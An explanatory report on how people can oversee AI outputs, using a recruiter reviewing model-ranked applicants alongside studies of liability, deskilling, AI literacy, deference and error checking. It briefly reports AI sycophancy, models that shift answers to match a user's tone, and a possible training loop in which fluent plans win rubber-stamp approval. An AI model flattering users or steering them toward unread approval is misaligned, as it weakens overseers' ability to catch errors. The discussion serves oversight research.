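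Laux adapts six principles from this tradition. Overseers should have to justify their decisions, serve for limited periods and, where possible, decide together with others. No single institution should have unlimited competence. Affected people should be able to challenge decisions and hold someone accountable, and the arrangement should be transparent. The recruiter's company might have her write a one-line reason for each rejection, have a different colleague review a sample every quarter, and let applicants appeal to somebody who had no part in the ranking.

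This answers part of Green's criticism. If the company assumes that the recruiter will miss things, her signature no longer counts as proof that all is well, and it is harder to blame her alone. But Laux derives his principles from democratic theory, not from trials with overseers, so Green could ask here too for evidence that they work. Collective oversight also brings back the risk, noted by Gaube and colleagues, that each overseer leaves the job to the other.

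Another defence of human oversight is that it provides somebody who answers for the decision, whether or not that person improves the result. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, list this as one of three ways in which oversight may make decisions fairer, along with reducing bias and bringing in empathy for a person's circumstances. Having somebody who answers for the decision matters because an AI system has no legal personality. No one can sue it, and it cannot compensate a victim or change its conduct for fear of having to.

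An applicant who knows who handled her application can ask why it failed, point out that the summary left out her certificate and request another look. Even if the model's ranking was more accurate on average than the recruiter's would have been, that does not help her. This is a good reason to require a named human, and Green's evidence about accuracy does not weaken it.

However, the person named must be able to do more than report the ranking. Corrêa and colleagues connect accountability closely with liability, but a company can separate the two. It can have the recruiter explain the decision and reopen the file, but remain liable for any mistake itself. Corrêa and colleagues also judge that the AI Act provides only part of what accountability needs, partly because of how it divides oversight duties between providers and deployers, and because it has no provisions on organisation-level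 oversight.

### How mock jurors judge a radiologist

An experiment from 2025 gives some idea of what happens when the named human ends up in court. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues presented more than 1,300 American adults with a hypothetical malpractice case in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the story and asked them whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who sided with the patient, as reported in 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025).

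| What participants learnt | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too, and they heard how often its all-clear is wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI had found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

When the radiologist and the AI both missed the problem, the participants' verdicts did not differ significantly from those in the version without AI. When the AI found the bleed and the radiologist missed it, the share of verdicts against the radiologist was 22.9 percentage points higher than when both missed it. For the cancer, the difference was 13.5 points. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein says that the size of the effect surprised the team.

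The participants judged only cases in which the patient really was ill, so an AI that disagreed with the radiologist was always right. In a hospital, many such disagreements are false alarms. A radiologist who correctly dismisses one saves the patient further tests or an operation, and no one sues. If doctors expect jurors to reason as these participants did, they protect themselves best by accepting every alarm, and they stop providing the independent judgement the hospital employs them for.

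Only about a third of participants who learnt the AI's false omission rate blamed the radiologist for the missed bleed, compared with half of those who did not learn it. This rate is the share of the AI's all-clear results that are wrong. Perhaps it reminded participants that some bleeds are hard for anyone to find. A doctor or hospital therefore has a practical reason to obtain these rates from the supplier before using the software. The rates also help in deciding when to trust it.

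The participants read short descriptions with much less detail than real jurors hear, so the percentages are a poor forecast of actual verdicts. The comparisons between versions are more informative, because only the story about the AI changed. A follow-up with the same hypothetical case, Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, found that the way a clinic fits AI into the reading of scans also affects how liable the radiologist seems. The hospital often makes that choice, and the radiologist who signs the report has to work with it.

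## Acquiring the competence to judge outputs

From December 2027, EU employers will have to assign competent people to oversee newly marketed hiring software. That competence includes understanding the job being filled as well as the software. Someone who knows how a language model works can still be a poor judge of a shortlist for a shift planner job if she doesn't know what a shift planner does.

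### What a competent recruiter notices

Suppose the model's summary of one applicant reads, "Six years as a shop manager, then a two-year gap. No experience of shift planning", and the model ranks her 131st.

A recruiter who knows about shift planning will doubt the last sentence. Shop managers often draw up staff rotas, so the applicant may have planned shifts for six years without calling it that.

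She knows how to follow up that doubt because she understands the system. She could ask the model whether it is sure, but chatbots are prone to sycophancy. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes that sycophantic models endorse what users say and do more often than other people would. If the model changes its answer, it may only be responding to her tone, so she opens the CV instead.

The user can easily overlook her own limits, because nothing in the summary points to them. She may never have planned a shift herself, or she may have stopped reading closely after the first hundred summaries. If she realises this, she can ask the warehouse manager about the job or return to the list the next morning.

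She also needs to know something about the people affected. People leave work to care for a parent or recover from an illness, and neither reason shows that an applicant cannot plan shifts.

None of this helps the applicant unless the recruiter can act on a doubt. She has to know how to correct a summary, rerun the ranking and hold back a rejection, and whom to tell if the same mistake keeps appearing. Her employer also has to let her do these things.

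Her knowledge of the system will go out of date first. The direction of bias in hiring models has changed within a few years, while the demands of night work have hardly changed.

### What two frameworks ask learners to do

On 18 June 2026, the OECD and the European Commission launched the final version of the AILit Framework for teaching AI literacy in schools. *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (Rowe, 2026) reports that more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on the draft. The framework sets out 19 competences, each at three levels, with a classroom task for each level. In one task, pupils check a model's restaurant tips for visitors to their home town, first against other sources and then against their own sense of what a visitor would enjoy.

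*The AI Fluency Framework*, by Rick Dakan of Ringling College of Art and Design and Joseph Feller of University College Cork, is shorter and is not limited to schools. It names four competencies. Delegation is deciding which work to give to AI, Description is telling the system what one wants, Discernment is evaluating what comes back, and Diligence is using AI responsibly. Dakan and Feller developed their courses with Anthropic, and the introductory one takes three to four hours. Anthropic's *AI Fluency*, a glossary of the framework's terms, divides each competency into narrower skills.

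| What the recruiter needs | AILit Framework | Dakan and Feller |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the subject | Compare outputs with trusted sources and one's own experience | Understand the work before involving AI; judge accuracy and relevance |
| Knowledge of the system | Read documents describing a system's training data, uses and limits | Know what different systems can and cannot do |
| Knowledge of her own limits | Mark which changes to an essay came from AI, and reflect on them | No separate skill |
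| Knowledge of the people affected | Consider who may benefit from a use of AI and who may be harmed | Be honest about AI's role with everyone who needs to know |
| Ability to act on a doubt | Accept, revise or reject an output and justify the choice | Verify and vouch for whatever one uses or shares |

Both frameworks treat moral judgement as something people can learn, but Diligence is mainly about the user's own conduct. A recruiter could choose her tools thoughtfully, admit that she used AI and vouch for every summary, and still reject every applicant with a career gap. In the AILit Framework, by contrast, learners at the advanced level evaluate a use of AI against several ethical principles and weigh the trade-offs. Rowe adds that ethical questions arise in all the competences, and that learners should recognise when not using AI is the responsible choice.

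This is harder to assess than fact-checking. In many AILit tasks, pupils defend a choice to classmates or a teacher, who can judge their reasons even if no single answer is correct. Dakan and Feller offer teachers a course that covers assessments and assignments. KI-Campus' *AI Literacy Framework published by OECD and the European Commission* (2026) reports that the framework contributes to the 2029 round of PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, which will assess media and AI literacy for the first time.

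An exam question about whether a system is fair reveals what to look for. An assessor could test whether a recruiter notices unfairness unprompted by giving her twenty ordinary applicant summaries, including one that marks someone down for a career gap, and watching what she does.

The AILit Framework states that AI only simulates critical thinking and ethical reasoning. Whatever its philosophical merits, this view could easily lead a pupil to conclude that a model will be bad at finding flaws in an argument, when current models are often better at it than the pupil.

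### Whether AI literacy improves judgement

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) found that knowing more about AI was weakly associated with being a worse judge of the work one does with it. They gave 246 people in the United States 20 logic problems based on the Law School Admission Test to solve with ChatGPT-4o. Participants had to prompt ChatGPT at least once for each problem and rate their confidence in each answer. At the end, they estimated how many they had got right.

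On average, the participants solved 12.98 problems with ChatGPT's help and believed they had solved 16.50. The AI helped, because an earlier sample of 3,543 people who worked without it averaged 9.45. But ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65, slightly more than the participants' average with its help, although 55 per cent of them scored higher than that.

Participants were barely more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, with average ratings of 82 and 77 out of 100. Given one correct and one incorrect answer from the same participant, the correct one had the higher confidence rating about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

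The participants also estimated that ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.7 problems, about four too many. They overestimated their own score by almost the same amount, so most of their error may have come from misjudging the system. If so, a recruiter would benefit more from learning how often this model's summaries are wrong than from general advice to be humble.

Participants rated their own AI literacy on a questionnaire. Those who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores more, with a correlation of 0.21 (1 would be a perfect match). The questionnaire's other two parts, on critical appraisal and practical use, had no significant relation to the size of the error. Confident people may simply rate themselves highly on every question, so the data do not establish that AI literacy causes overconfidence. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, nevertheless says in Aalto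 University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". The researchers did not train anyone, so the result also does not show that a course would do harm.

Aalto University describes a second experiment, which included people working without AI and offered extra pay for accurate self-assessment. AI users still overestimated their performance. Most participants rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question, and often just pasted the question in and accepted the answer.

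Current models would solve many more of these problems, so an estimate of 16 or 17 might no longer be too high. The weak link between confidence and correctness will probably matter for longer, because it affects any answers a model still gets wrong.

In another experiment, reported in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, researchers deliberately chose a model that was usually wrong on their questions. Participants without AI admitted that they did not know 44 per cent of the time and answered correctly 27 per cent of the time. With AI, these figures fell to 3 and 9 per cent. Paying participants for accuracy raised them only to 8 and 16 per cent. The experiment shows how easily people can fail to recognise that they don't know something when an answer is available. The recruiter needs to recognise this when she reads a translation from Finnish.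 Because the model was usually wrong, the experiment does not show how people fare with a good one.

Some evidence suggests that design can change how people work. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) divided 704 people into five groups and found that feedback on their own thinking led participants to hand less work to a language model. The feedback did not make them significantly better at predicting their scores on a final test. Participants underestimated themselves by between half a point and one point out of six on average, so overconfidence is not universal. An employer may find it easier to change a recruiter's working habits than to improve her ability to judge her own performance.

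### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Users also have to stay competent while they use the system. Bainbridge's 1983 paper, which described the monitor's task as impossible, gave several reasons why automation makes this difficult. Designers see the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. They leave the operator to do the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which may be the hardest, and to take over when the machine fails.

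Skills fade without practice, yet operators need more skill than usual when they take over from an automated system, because something has already gone wrong. The better the system works, the less often they practise. Bainbridge therefore thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in operator training.

She also pointed out that the first people to monitor an automated plant had once run it by hand, but their successors never had. A trainee recruiter who starts with a ranking tool is in the same position as those successors, and faces the loss of skill that Cooley feared.

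### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known measurement of skill loss comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that doctors get worse at working without AI after it is introduced. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland, comparing colonoscopies they performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after.

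A drop of six percentage points matters to patients because doctors who miss more adenomas have more patients who later develop bowel cancer. But the researchers did not assign procedures at random, and each period lasted only three months. A change in the mix of patients or a seasonal effect could explain some of the drop.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies performed before the doctors had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The researchers counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

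| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had access to it. Their rate looks higher after they lost access than at the start, but the difference was not significant, so there is no clear evidence that they learnt from it. Experienced doctors showed no measurable gain or loss.

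The two results conflict less than they seem to. The margin of error for the experienced Norwegian doctors includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The studies also counted different things, and some of the inexperienced doctors performed fewer than thirty procedures in the last phase. Together, the studies do not settle whether a few months of AI use makes experienced doctors worse at spotting abnormalities.

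### Learning a skill with AI in the room

People who have not yet learned a skill are at greater risk. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks using a software library that none of them had used before. Half could consult an AI assistant able to write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The researchers worked on the study at Anthropic, which sells programming assistants and so had no commercial reason to want to find that such tools impair learning.

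Anthropic reports that the group with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for the group without it. The AI group was not significantly faster. The widest gap was on debugging questions, which test whether someone can see that code is wrong and explain why. Reviewers of AI-written code need this ability. Shen and Tamkin attribute the gap to practice, because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them.

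They then watched the screen recordings and identified six ways of using the assistant.

| How participants used the assistant | Number | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed everything over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
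| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Half of these participants scored about as well as the group without AI, or better. But the groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener learners. A trainee recruiter could still try this approach with little effort. After the model ranks two applicants, she could ask which requirement separated them and then find the evidence in both CVs herself.

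Larger and less controlled data also suggest that the effect depends on the learner. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except for those linked to the teams of two elite contests. Elite programmers may use AI to add to their practice while others use it to replace practice, but the records cannot prove this. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people asked for help more often when it cost them less, and that those who asked did worse once the help was gone, though this may be partly because weaker solvers asked more often.

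*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that current evidence does not prove AI is eroding learning at scale. Experiments can measure learning but involve few people, while records of everyday AI use cover millions of people but do not show what they learn. Dolan (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?*, describes a review concluding that specific learned skills can erode but that basic mental abilities are probably more resilient. A ranking tool is therefore unlikely to reduce the recruiter's intelligence, but it could well weaken her ability to read a CV.

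### Why supervising agents may wear people down

In August 2026, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi extended Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Their thesis is that "oversight degrades the overseer".

Someone using an agent has to pursue her own goal and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, reasoning and messages faster than she can read them, and keeps asking for approval, until she approves its requests without paying attention. Meanwhile she does less of the underlying work and loses the knowledge she would need to recognise a mistake.

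Mitchell and her co-authors also describe a risk for later systems. Developers often train models on signs of user approval. If a tired user approves a plan because it reads smoothly, training treats the approval as a success and favours confident plans that are easy to skim. Users will then find it even easier to approve the next plan without reading it.

They present this feedback loop as a possibility, and the evidence for the other steps is uneven. Much of it comes from older kinds of automation or from programmers' own accounts of losing concentration, and the Norwegian trial suggests that skill does not always fade. But even an expert who has lost no skill may become inattentive after approving three hundred outputs in an afternoon, and miss an error she would have caught that morning.

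Their remedies are for developers and deployers, not users. Developers could have the recruiter record her own view of an applicant before she sees the agent's assessment, or ask her at important moments what evidence would change her mind. They could also group related actions so she can judge them together.

Employers could schedule regular work without AI, rotate people between tasks and enforce breaks. They could drop targets that reward volume, and avoid appointing overseers who benefit when the agent's work is approved. They could also plant known errors, called canaries, to see whether overseers catch them. If the recruiter misses a canary, she may need a rest, a different task or more training.

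Mitchell and her co-authors concede that monitoring overseers in this way is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results in performance reviews. A recruiter who fears this may learn little beyond how to spot the canaries. Early evidence also suggests that people dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less.

Some critics expect people to adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and her co-authors reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and the user has to follow a plan while the agent carries it out. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. Shen and Tamkin's experiment gives the critics some support, since half of the programmers classified found a way of using AI that preserved their learning without being told to. The other half did not, which is a good reason to build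 the better habits into the software and the working day.

Other critics expect better-aligned agents to make oversight unnecessary. Supporters of oversight reply that nobody has demonstrated this yet, and that training on user preferences cannot achieve it while users prefer fluent, agreeable answers. An agent could also have good intentions without knowing what a particular company needs from a shift planner.

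### Whether literacy makes users pay for unsafe products

Mitchell and her co-authors say that the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on users, although developers and deployers should share it. This leads to an objection to AI literacy as a whole. If a model's summaries omit certificates, a developer may find it cheaper to tell a million recruiters to check than to fix the model. The recruiters then spend time checking, and their reputations suffer when they miss something. Anthropic's role strengthens the objection, because it sells language models and co-produced a course that asks users to take responsibility for verifying outputs.

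The objection holds for faults that a developer can find once on everyone's behalf. A developer can test thousands of summaries to learn how often they omit a qualification, and whether this happens more with foreign CVs. A recruiter with two hundred applicants cannot measure this reliably, and training every recruiter to try would be wasteful.

Other faults depend on facts that the developer does not have. Testing cannot reveal that the last planner left because of the night shifts, or that the warehouse manager would accept a Polish certificate in place of a German one. However safe the product is, someone at the company has to know these things and notice when a ranking ignores them.

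Literacy can also help users shift the burden of checking back to suppliers. In "Shape AI", one of the AILit Framework's four domains, learners test systems against their own criteria and propose improvements. A recruiter who has learnt to ask a supplier for its system's omission rate is a more demanding customer than one who has learnt only to double-check outputs.

The objection is strongest when an organisation offers training instead of better conditions or a better product. An employer may satisfy the EU's weakened literacy duty with a sensible course and still expect forty decisions an hour, which leaves the recruiter no time to use what she learnt. Similarly, if recruiters report that the summaries keep omitting certificates and the supplier responds by adding a lesson on how to check for them, its customers are left to correct the product's errors themselves.

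## Deciding how much to check, and checking for errors

Even if she is well trained, the recruiter has only one morning to review two hundred summaries. She gains little from the model if she compares every line with the CVs, but she passes on its errors if she compares none. How she divides her time depends first on how much weight the model's output deserves relative to her own opinion.

### Deferring to a system that is usually right

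Philosophers have long disagreed about how a layperson should treat an expert's view. Preemptionists hold that she should adopt it and let it replace all her own reasons on the subject. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022) surveys the dispute and rejects preemptionism. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) examines whether preemptionism should apply to AI systems that outperform people in some field. If it should, a recruiter who concludes from a CV that the applicant has experience planning shifts should drop that conclusion when a more accurate model outputs the opposite.

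The main argument for preemptionism is based on track records. If a system is right more often than its user, she will be right most often by copying it, even when she disagrees with it.

Some invented numbers show how far this argument reaches. Suppose the model judges correctly whether an applicant meets a requirement 95 times in 100, the recruiter manages 80, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 23 applicants in every 100. The model will be right about 19 of them and the recruiter about 4, so she would do badly to overrule it whenever they disagree. But those 4 are most of the model's 5 errors. Only one error lies among the 77 applicants on whom they agree. Her opinion is a poor substitute for the model's answer and a very good guide to which answers to check, and she loses that guide if she discards her own reasons. (If the same odd CVs confuse them both, more errors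 will sit among the agreements.)

Lange rejects preemptionism for other reasons. An authority may not have considered something the user knows, and a system's high success rate encourages users to assume that it has. Users who replace their own reasons with an output that comes without reasons also end up with no grounds for their belief. Lange argues too that AI systems lack the hesitation that shows when a human expert has reached the limits of their knowledge. This last point applies better to an image classifier than to a current language model, which often states doubts and gives reasons, although the stated reasons may not be what produced the answer.

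Lange would have the user treat the output as one reason among others, though a weighty one. She defers by default, but withholds deference in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system. A tool tested on English CVs may be unreliable on Finnish ones.
- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors, such as three summaries in a row that omit a certificate.
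- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has a reason that the system plausibly did not consider, such as why the last planner left.

In most cases this leads to the same action as preemptionism. The preemptionist can also respond to some warning signs. Jäger reports Thomas Grundmann's view that a layperson can doubt an authority if other authorities disagree, it has made a logical mistake, or its claim has false implications in another field. A doctor who suddenly prescribes 4,000 pills a day has stopped being an authority. The two views differ mainly over the last item on Lange's list, evidence about the question itself. Jennifer Lackey, in *To preempt or not to preempt*, argues that neither always replacing one's reasons nor always adding the authority's to them is a sound general policy.

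On both views, a system needs a track record on the kind of question at hand. Jäger adds that it must be substantially more accurate than the user, since someone who is right 80 per cent of the time is hardly an authority for someone who is right 78 per cent of the time. Lange also requires continuing reliability checks and a way for users to notice problems, and concludes that few systems available at the time qualified. Models have become much more accurate since then, but the recruiter still rarely has a record of this model's accuracy on this company's applicants.

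Some philosophers deny that an AI system could be an authority of this kind. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI systems cannot have genuine expertise. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, answer a similar argument by saying that a system could be a source of authority without being an expert. The recruiter doesn't need to settle this question, because a system's error rate is the same whichever side is right.

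### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making when the loss it can be expected to prevent exceeds what it costs:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the output contains an error, d is the chance that the check finds the error if there is one, L is the loss avoided by finding it, and c is the cost of the check.

Suppose the model lists an applicant's safety certificate as valid. If the certificate is invalid, the company will have to pay 5,000 euros for a temporary planner. A call to the issuing body costs 20 euros of the recruiter's time and would expose an invalid certificate only 60 per cent of the time, because the body's records are incomplete. If the model is wrong about certificates 2 per cent of the time, the call saves 0.02 × 0.6 × 5,000 = 60 euros on average, three times its cost. If the model is wrong only 0.2 per cent of the time, the call saves 6 euros on average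 and isn't worth making. The call breaks even at an error rate of about 0.67 per cent.

People often consider how likely an error is (p) and how much harm it would do (L), but forget how likely a check is to catch it (d). Rereading a fluent summary of a CV without opening the CV has almost no chance of revealing an omission, so it is a waste of time however much is at stake.

L is the loss that the check prevents, which may be much smaller than the damage the error could do. If the recruiter always inspects the original certificate at interview, an earlier call to verify it prevents little. Checking the summary of an applicant she is about to reject can prevent more, because nobody will look at that CV again. The applicant would bear that loss, and almost none of it would appear in her employer's accounts, but she still has to include it in L.

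The rule also shows when to stop checking. If the call finds no problem, the chance of an invalid certificate falls from 2 per cent to about 0.8 per cent. A second, equally good check at the same price would then save about 24 euros, just enough to justify it, and a third would save about 10, which is too little. This holds only if the second check could find what the first one missed, which calling the same office again would not do.

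Often nobody can estimate L. The user can then calculate how large the loss would have to be to justify the check, which is c / (p × d).

A voter who asks a chatbot how to register can do this calculation in her head. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9 per cent of their answers on voting logistics were inaccurate or outdated, and 5.9 per cent of the answers had errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The second figure is the right p if the loss she cares about is her vote.

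Suppose looking up the rules on the election office's website takes five minutes and would expose 95 per cent of errors. Checking is then worthwhile if the voter would rather give up an hour and a half than lose her vote. With the full 13.9 per cent, that threshold drops to under 40 minutes. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box US elections* (2026) found that 12 per cent of answers to its generic English questions could meaningfully mislead, which puts the threshold at about 44 minutes. Most people who intend to vote should therefore check. If the rate of misleading answers fell to 1 per cent, the threshold would rise to almost nine hours, and the decision would depend much more on the voter.

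An average also hides differences between systems. On voting questions, NPR reports, Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, though the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web. In one error, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Unlike a deadline that is too early, one that is too late can keep someone from voting, so dates are worth checking even when the rest of an answer is not.

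Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026) describes a quicker check suggested by David Rand of Cornell University, which is to ask several models the same question and look into any differences. This takes a minute but is less likely to catch an error, because the models may have drawn on the same outdated page. States United's *AI and Elections* says that American voting rules vary by state, county and precinct and change with every election, which leaves many outdated pages online. NPR reports that campaigns also write material specifically for chatbots to repeat. Disagreement between models is therefore a good reason to check the official source, though agreement is only weak evidence that an answer is correct.

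### What a sample can reveal

The rule needs a value for p, and the recruiter can estimate one by checking a random sample. If a fraction e of all outputs contain an error, and she reviews n of them, the chance that she meets at least one error is

1 − (1 − e)^n

Each output is free of error with probability 1 − e, so all n are free of error with probability (1 − e)^n, and at least one contains an error with probability 1 − (1 − e)^n.

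| True error rate | 100 cases reviewed | 500 cases reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% |

A hundred flawless cases are good evidence that the error rate is below 3 per cent, but a system that fails one person in a hundred would still produce a hundred flawless cases more than a third of the time. The formula also holds only if the reviewer recognises every error she meets. If she catches only 60 per cent of them, her chance of finding at least one error falls from the 63 per cent in the table to 45 per cent.

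Utah is using staged review to decide how far to trust an AI with prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the state let Nolla Health offer software that prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit, with three stages of physician review. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a physician has to approve each of the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance. Prescriptions for patients 101 to 500 go out at once, and physicians look them over weekly. From then on, they check at least 10 per cent once a month.

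The first stage would very probably expose a fault that affects 3 per cent of patients, but could easily miss one that affects 1 per cent. By the five-hundredth patient, a 1 per cent fault would almost certainly have been found, but up to 400 people would have received prescriptions that nobody reviewed beforehand. The last stage can still detect a change in the error rate, but it does little to protect individual patients, because reviewers may never see nine out of ten wrong prescriptions. This arrangement is reasonable for eight creams and gels whose likely side effects are redness and peeling, but it would not be for a drug that could kill someone.

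According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), Nolla can move to the next stage only if it reaches at least 95 per cent agreement with the reviewing physicians and misses no "hard stops", patients it should refer to a physician because the drug is unsuitable for them. A system whose true rate of agreement was 90 per cent would have only about a 6 per cent chance of passing the first test on 100 cases. The second test may be weaker, because only hard-stop patients count towards it. If there are five among the first 100 patients, a system that misses one hard stop in five still has about a one in three chance of catching them all.

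Measured agreement may also be too high. A physician who finds a finished prescription acceptable might have written a different one if she had started from the photographs. The comparison would be fairer if, for at least some patients, she wrote her own prescription before seeing the finished one.

Checking more cases makes it easier to find rare errors. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL, in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. That many could reveal a fault affecting one patient in a thousand, if the test cases resemble the people who now use the app. In another Utah pilot, a company called Legion uses AI to renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce requires over 98 per cent agreement on the first 250 requests and over 99 per cent on the next 1,000 before random sampling begins.

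The recruiter can do something similar on a small scale. If 5 per cent of the 200 summaries omit something important and she checks 40, she has roughly a nine in ten chance of finding at least one faulty summary. If she finds none, she still can't rule out an error rate of several per cent. She should draw the 40 at random rather than from the top of the list, because applicants whom errors have pushed down will be further down. She should also check every unusual CV, since a random 40 might include only one of five foreign applications. When the supplier changes the model, her estimate is out of date and she needs a new sample.

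### Checks for particular kinds of output

Checking a citation means confirming, in order, that the source exists, that it supports the specific claim, and that it is still current and relevant. The first check takes a minute in a library catalogue or on the publisher's website, and courts have fined lawyers who left it out. Asking the same chatbot whether the source is real doesn't count. The second check takes longer and is easier to skip, because a working link looks like proof. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) argues that citations alone don't allow users to evaluate a claim. Users also need to be able to tell whether the source supports the claim, how strongly, and why the system selected it. If the model cites a study to show that people with night-shift experience stay longer in the job, the recruiter may find that the study exists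 but followed hospital nurses for six months.

She should make a rough estimate of a number before looking at it closely. Suppose the model reports that 35 per cent of the 200 applicants have planned shifts. That would be 70 people, which seems a lot. She asks for the names, counts 35, and realises that the model has turned a count into a percentage. A number can also have the wrong unit, or describe the wrong date or group. Recalculating a salary figure won't show whether it is gross or net, or last year's or this year's, so she has to find its source.

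She can check code by running it. If the model writes a spreadsheet script that adds up each applicant's years of experience, she can work out the answer for five CVs by hand and compare. The five should include awkward cases, such as two part-time jobs held at once, a job with no end date, and an American CV that puts the month before the day. She should run the script on a copy of the data, especially if it can delete rows or send messages. The model can write further tests, but someone has to confirm the expected answers, because if the script is based on a misreading of the task, the tests may be too.

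A summary can add information that is not in the source, and it can also omit information. To find additions, the recruiter checks each statement in the summary against the CV, but this never reveals omissions. To find those, she has to start from the CV and check the summary against it. It helps to list beforehand the few facts that would change her decision, such as the certificate, shift planning and availability at night. She then looks for only those facts in each CV she samples.

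An argument is harder to check, since every sentence can be true and the conclusion still not follow. Suppose a model produces an argument that the company should stop requiring a certificate because few applicants have one and new staff can earn it within a month. The user should first check the premise the conclusion depends on most, which is probably that new staff can earn the certificate within a month. She can then open a new conversation and ask for the best case against the proposal without revealing which side she is on, so that the response is less likely to be skewed toward her opinion.

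The length of a passage doesn't indicate how difficult it is. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that an AI-written proof spends pages on routine preparation and then introduces its crucial step in the fourth section as if it were obvious. Yuen writes that a paper like this would normally arouse suspicion.

### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, a user can sometimes rely on a result without following the argument. On 18 October 2026, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026) reports that a version in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, followed the next day. OpenAI has published both versions of the proof.

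Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel, which accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from earlier steps or from the stated assumptions. Someone who can't follow the proof can run the kernel on it, so they need to trust a short program that many people have examined rather than the model that wrote the proof. In the checking rule, d is close to 1 for errors of logic and c is a little computing time. Scientific American says certification in Lean "all but guarantees" correctness.

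*Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, explains that Lean's kernel guarantees only the statement as someone wrote it in Lean, and that a person has to judge whether this is the conjecture named in the title. Lean gives no warning if they differ, and the result is then a theorem that is true but "off target".

The recruiter could make the same kind of mistake. She wants to know whether everyone with the certificate is on the shortlist. If she instead has a program check whether everyone on the shortlist has the certificate, it can return a correct "yes" while ten people with the certificate are missing from the list.

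A reader also has to check the file for openly declared gaps. In Lean, an author can write "sorry" in place of a missing step or add her own assumption. Anyone can search for these, and noze found neither in the main files of an earlier OpenAI release of ten results.

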